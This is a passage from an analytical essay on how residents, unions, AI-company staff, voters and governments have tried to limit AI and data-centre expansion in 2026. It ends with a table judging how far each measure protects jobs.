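These totals may overstate what opponents have stopped, because Data Center Watch adds delays to cancellations, and a delayed project may still go ahead. Data Center Watch also sells reports on political risk, so it has some interest in finding a lot of it. Other projects would have been late even without opposition. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) cites an estimate that up to half of the data centres due to open worldwide in 2026 could face delays, partly because power and grid equipment are scarce. Meanwhile, spending on data-centre construction in the United States reached $7.5 billion in August 2026, 75 percent more than a year earlier. Goreham (2026), in *Data Centers Are Controversial, But It’s Not Stopping Construction*, uses this Census Bureau figure to argue that opponents are only moving construction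 from one place to another.

Still, residents can defeat even a very rich company. Amazon paid $427 million for a former university campus in Loudoun County, Virginia, and planned four data centres there. In October 2026, after widespread local opposition, it promised never to build any on the site and agreed to give the county 25 acres of it. The county gets about 39 percent of its budget from taxes on data centres, according to Freedom Bunker's *Data Center Alley Goes Dark* (2026). On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres and favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Some were moratoria lasting only a few months. The most common kind was a cap on electricity demand, typically 25 megawatts, which allows ordinary data centres but blocks the giant ones that companies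 build for AI. At a campus in Abilene, Texas, six buildings use about 618 megawatts, so each uses on average about four times that cap.

A resident's power to refuse a data centre does not depend on anyone's labour. Retired and unemployed people can vote for county officials, speak at a zoning hearing or sign a petition, and their refusal hinders the developer as much as a worker's would. Data centres also employ few people once they are running. Kern (2026) points out in *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze* that Oracle representatives have promised 1,000 long-term jobs at Abilene, but the Texas Tribune put the number needed to run the campus at about 100. A town that refuses a data centre may therefore lose a lot of tax revenue but few permanent jobs. This leverage could survive full automation, provided that people can still vote out the officials who issue the permits.

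Blocking a data centre does little to protect people's jobs, however. If Loudoun County keeps one out, an insurer there can still replace its clerks with AI that runs in Ohio. Refusals would protect the clerks only if enough places refused to make computing scarce and AI too expensive to replace people. There are slight signs of scarcity. The National Law Review cites early market commentary that data centres already in operation are becoming more valuable because local limits hold back new competitors. The owners of existing centres could therefore profit from the backlash, as some steam-mill owners may have profited from the 1833 factory act.

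### The Texas pause

In August 2026 Texas used this lever statewide, although its government had welcomed the industry. Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, told regulators and the main grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), to stop approving grid connections for data centres until they had finished an audit (Webb, 2026, *Texas data center approval halt scrambles grid plans*). ERCOT had already planned to audit several proposals. Abbott changed the timetable and added requirements, and the audit was to cover up to 300 projects, mostly data centres (Cobler, 2026, *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals*). By November ERCOT was questioning 465 projects.

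Mondaq's *Texas Governor Directs A Halt On Data Center Permitting* (2026) reports that Abbott then ordered an audit of data centres' water use on 14 September, and on 21 September told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for the centres. The second order closed a gap in the first, because a developer that builds its own gas-fired power plant may need no grid connection but does need an air-pollution permit.

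In October two campaign groups noticed that some construction permits were still going through despite the pause, and the agency then suspended them and shut down its automated filing system, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. On 3 November Abbott lost re-election to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had promised to keep approvals on hold until legislators passed new laws. She was due to take office in January 2027, but the agency resumed normal permitting on 16 November, more than three weeks before ERCOT planned to report its findings. One of the first permits went to SpaceX for a $24 billion data centre, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*.

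The pause probably stopped less building than it seemed to. Companies had asked ERCOT to connect projects that would use 474 gigawatts, more than five times the highest demand the grid has ever met. Kern reports that the state's utility regulator expected much of this demand never to arrive, and some developers had applied in several places for the same project.

Developers also have ways around refusals. Some supply their own power. Chevron, for example, is building a plant for Microsoft with no grid connection. Others sue. Hill County, Texas, banned data centres in its rural areas for a year but withdrew the ban after a developer sued, according to TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed* (2026). Developers can also try to buy consent. UA.News' *Over a quarter of Pennsylvania data center projects halted or delayed* reports a resident's claim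 that a developer offered households $10,000 each to support a project that had already been rejected. Developers can also go to a county that wants the tax revenue, and in many states a project that already has its approvals can go ahead despite a new ban. If these options failed, a state or national government could take the decision away from counties. That would be hard while voters of both parties oppose data centres, but much easier if officeholders no longer worried about elections.

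### Strikes and scarce skills

Union contracts protect jobs more directly than zoning does. The Writers Guild of America struck for 148 days in 2023, and under its contract a film studio cannot require writers to use AI, or cut a writer's pay or credit because AI supplied a draft. In October 2024 about 45,000 dockworkers closed American ports from Maine to Texas for three days. Their new contract, which runs to 2030, raised pay by 62 percent and kept a ban on fully automated equipment.

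The two groups had different kinds of structural power. Dockworkers control a choke point, as coal miners did, and a strike of a few days delays goods for the whole country. Writers had skills that AI could not yet replace well enough for the studios. If AI learned to write scripts that audiences liked as much, the same strike would cost the studios far less, and they would have little reason to renew the clause. The dockworkers' ban blocks technology that already works, such as the automated cranes used in Chinese and Dutch ports, but it too expires unless the union can win it again.

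Both contracts bind employers, but they cover few people. Only about one American worker in ten belongs to a union, and most of the young programmers and call-centre staff whom AI seems to be affecting first do not. The workers who could put the most pressure on AI companies are their own researchers and engineers, because their skills are scarce and rivals compete to hire them. In November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless its board reinstated Sam Altman, the chief executive it had just dismissed, and the board gave way within days.

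They used that power to get their boss back. In 2026 OpenAI's staff used it for a more public purpose. Their objections led the company's president, Greg Brockman, to drop a planned $25 million donation to a political group that opposes strict AI laws. Employees of AI companies also published an open letter that July. A letter alone doesn't hurt an employer, but its signers could seriously damage a company by leaving. Their leverage may be short-lived, because AI companies are also trying to automate AI research. If they succeed, machines could replace researchers as they did the weavers, though the researchers would have helped build the machines.

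### Votes and AI money

Opinion polls suggest broad support for regulation. In a Gallup poll from September 2025, 80 percent of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. But respondents give up nothing by agreeing that there should be rules, and we learn little from their agreement about which rules they want. The Pew Research Center found Republicans and Democrats almost equally likely to be more concerned than excited about AI (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). In an Economist/YouGov poll that Goreham cites, 61 percent opposed a new data centre in their community.

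The effect of this on votes is less clear. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* reports exit polling in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres crucial or a major factor in their choice. But just before the election, HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026) noted that voters did not yet rank AI high among the issues that decided their vote. Both can be true, since a voter asked about data centres may call them a major factor and still care more about prices.

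Two networks of super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections, fought over AI in 2026. Leading the Future wanted light federal rules in place of state laws. Its donors included Brockman and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and it raised $125 million, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). Public First wanted stricter rules. Anthropic, an AI company that competes with OpenAI, gave half of the $80 million that Public First's main committee had raised.

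| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Light federal rules | Stricter oversight |
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Winners among the congressional candidates it backed | 41 of 48, with two races not yet called | 10 of 17 |

The win rates prove very little, because Leading the Future gave much of its money to candidates in safe seats. It took the most credit for the defeat of Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law. He lost a Democratic primary for Congress in June after the group spent $8 million against him. But Public First had spent $15 million supporting him, so money alone does not explain that result either. HR NEWS reports that after the primary, the two networks largely held back from contested races, which received only 5 percent of their direct spending.

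*Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that several Democrats made data centres an issue in the autumn and won, including Hinojosa in Texas and Sherrod Brown, who took a Senate seat in Ohio. Elon Musk, who owns SpaceX, had spent roughly $224 million supporting Republicans in Texas, who lost nearly every statewide race. AI was not the only reason Democrats won. They also won in South Carolina, in a national swing with many causes, and the Daily Yonder found that local data centres had a mixed effect on rural counties.

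The election fits Fred Block's account, in which a split among the powerful gives ordinary people a chance to win. AI companies and their investors funded both sides. But Public First's donors want AI companies to be safer, and have shown less interest in whether those companies replace people. Voters who want their jobs protected may find that their wealthiest ally has a different goal.

Winning seats is also much easier than passing a law. A federal AI law would need 60 votes in the Senate and the signature of a president who has championed the industry. The industry can get much of what it wants by blocking bills, while a campaign for regulation has to win at every stage.

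### State laws and the pressure against them

For now, most binding American rules on AI come from the states. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, will require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. California's ban on firing decisions made by AI alone addresses workers' concerns more directly, but it protects them only against careless or unfair dismissal. A company can still replace its whole accounts department with AI if a manager approves the dismissals.

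The federal government has tried to override such laws. A budget bill would have banned state AI regulation, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove the ban. That December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some federal money from states that kept them. Shapiro's essay describes the order as a ban, but an executive order cannot repeal a state law. Leading the Future has argued that companies need one national rule instead of fifty. This is a reasonable complaint, and a strong national law would also stop states from competing to be the most lenient. But if Congress overrode state laws and put little in their place, people would lose protection they already have.

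The European Union did pass a law for its whole market, the AI Act, but later delayed part of it. The Act classes software that screens job applicants or helps decide promotions and dismissals as high-risk, and the rules for such systems were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment that came into force in July 2026 delayed them to December 2027, and delayed the rules for AI built into certain products to August 2028. Officials said the technical standards were not ready, but companies had also complained that the rules would leave Europe further behind the United States and China.

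In September 2026 Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord that promised internal controls and outside auditors. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. AI companies are in the same position as the pottery firms of 1863. A company that delays a model for safety reasons may lose customers to a rival that does not, even if both signed the accord.

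### China's taxi drivers

Shapiro's claim that China postponed driverless taxis partly to spare its drivers is correct about one episode. In 2024, Wuhan residents protested against robotaxis run by the technology company Baidu, fearing that taxi drivers would lose work. Regulators froze approvals late that year to calm the public and resumed them in early 2025, according to The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*.

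A second freeze had a different cause. On 31 March 2026, more than 100 of Baidu's cars stalled in Wuhan and stranded their passengers, and the authorities stopped issuing new licences while they investigated safety. Some taxi drivers got their work back when the fleet left the roads, according to a Guardian report cited in *China's workers losing jobs due to rapid AI rollout* (2026), but nobody had planned it for their benefit.

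Elsewhere, officials have pressed ahead with driverless vehicles. Shenzhen adopted rules that let its government license robotaxis from July 2026, although its transport authority had called the market saturated. The city already had nearly 400,000 licensed drivers, who averaged about 13 fares a day. Langley, in *Shenzhen’s shift into robotaxis leaves drivers by the wayside*, quotes one of them calling the policy "incredibly cruel". In Shandong, senior officials want as many as 15,000 driverless delivery vehicles by the end of 2027. They have less reason to fear a protest, because many delivery workers there are in their sixties and few young people want to replace them.

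The Straits Times' *China wants more robots but not fewer workers* (2026) attributes the slow growth of robotaxi fleets to congestion and technical faults. It also describes signs of official concern about jobs. A five-year plan published in March says the country must prevent large-scale unemployment. In April a regulator issued a draft, which had not become a rule, telling developers not to use AI with the aim of replacing human employment. Chinese courts have also awarded compensation to office workers dismissed in favour of AI, though this does not restore their jobs.

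The evidence therefore supports a weaker claim than Shapiro's. Wuhan's drivers gained a delay of several months because of fear of unrest, and China's wish to beat American companies at driverless cars made a longer delay less likely.

### What the measures protect

Few of these measures protect anybody's livelihood, and most of those that do cover small groups or last a short time.

| Measure | What it mainly protects | Does it bind? | Has competition weakened it? |
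|---|---|---|---|
| Local limits on data centres | Local amenity and electricity bills | Yes, for most new projects | Yes, developers can build elsewhere |
| Texas pause, 2026 | The grid, water and household bills | Yes, but some permits got through | Not clearly; officials restarted permits early |
| Writers' contract, 2023 | Livelihoods | Yes, for studios that signed | Producers outside the contract can ignore it |
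| Dockworkers' contract, to 2030 | Livelihoods | Yes | Little so far, since most cargo has few other routes |
| California's ban on firing by AI alone | Fair treatment at work | Yes | Employers can still cut jobs |
| New York's AI safety law | Safety | From January 2027 | The federal government is trying to override state laws |
| EU high-risk duties | Safety and rights, including at work | Not until 2027 and 2028 | Yes, fear of falling behind contributed to the delay |
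| White House accord | Safety | No | Any signer can gain by doing less than it promised |
| China's robotaxi freeze, 2024–25 | Livelihoods | Yes, for several months | Probably, through rivalry with the United States |

Data centres attract the strongest opposition because residents can see them and a single refusal can stop one. When a bank buys software instead of hiring graduates, it meets less opposition because nobody can identify who would have been hired.

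Critics think the backlash itself does harm. Goreham argues that places which refuse data centres give up construction work, tax revenue and growth, and Froman complains that the public debate almost ignores what AI could do for medical research and education. If AI speeds up the discovery of treatments, people who had no say in local zoning decisions will die because of the delay. Opposition can also push developers to use their own gas-fired plants, which may be dirtier than the grid. Wooldridge, who thinks the grievances are real, warns that they could turn into terrorism if governments handle them badly.

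The harm from delay depends on how much construction actually stops, and Goreham's own figures suggest that little does. He also reports several changes that look like gains from the protests. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft no longer ask local governments to sign secrecy agreements, developers hold open meetings early on, and more than 300 companies, utilities and governors have signed a pledge that developers will pay for the power they need. Few residents would have got these terms by welcoming every project. But the critics are right that refusing a building is a crude way to influence a technology, because it slows medical research as well as call-centre software.

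In *As we contemplate possibilities of AI, it is wreaking enduring transformations*, Mehta (2026) thinks AI is binding capital and the state together. Manufacturers used to discipline governments by threatening to move abroad, but AI companies depend on data centres, chip factories and power grids that cannot move. Companies need permits, energy and data, and governments want technological strength and better surveillance, so each has reason to help the other control the public. He calls this "a re-embedding of capital in the state", rather than a return of markets to society. He concedes that he overstates how coherent the change is, and that labour still matters.

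Mehta is right that immovable assets weaken the threat of capital flight, which defeated Blum and Mitterrand, but only once a company has built them. Before that, it can make counties or countries compete for the project, which is why local bans have moved many more projects than they have stopped. The Texas pause is also evidence against Mehta, since a governor friendly to the industry turned against it when voters objected. Permits resumed early after the governor's defeat, though, which fits Mehta's account better. Governments also come to depend on what they have allowed. Loudoun County could turn down one more group of data centres, but it could not close the ones it already has without losing more than a third of its budget.
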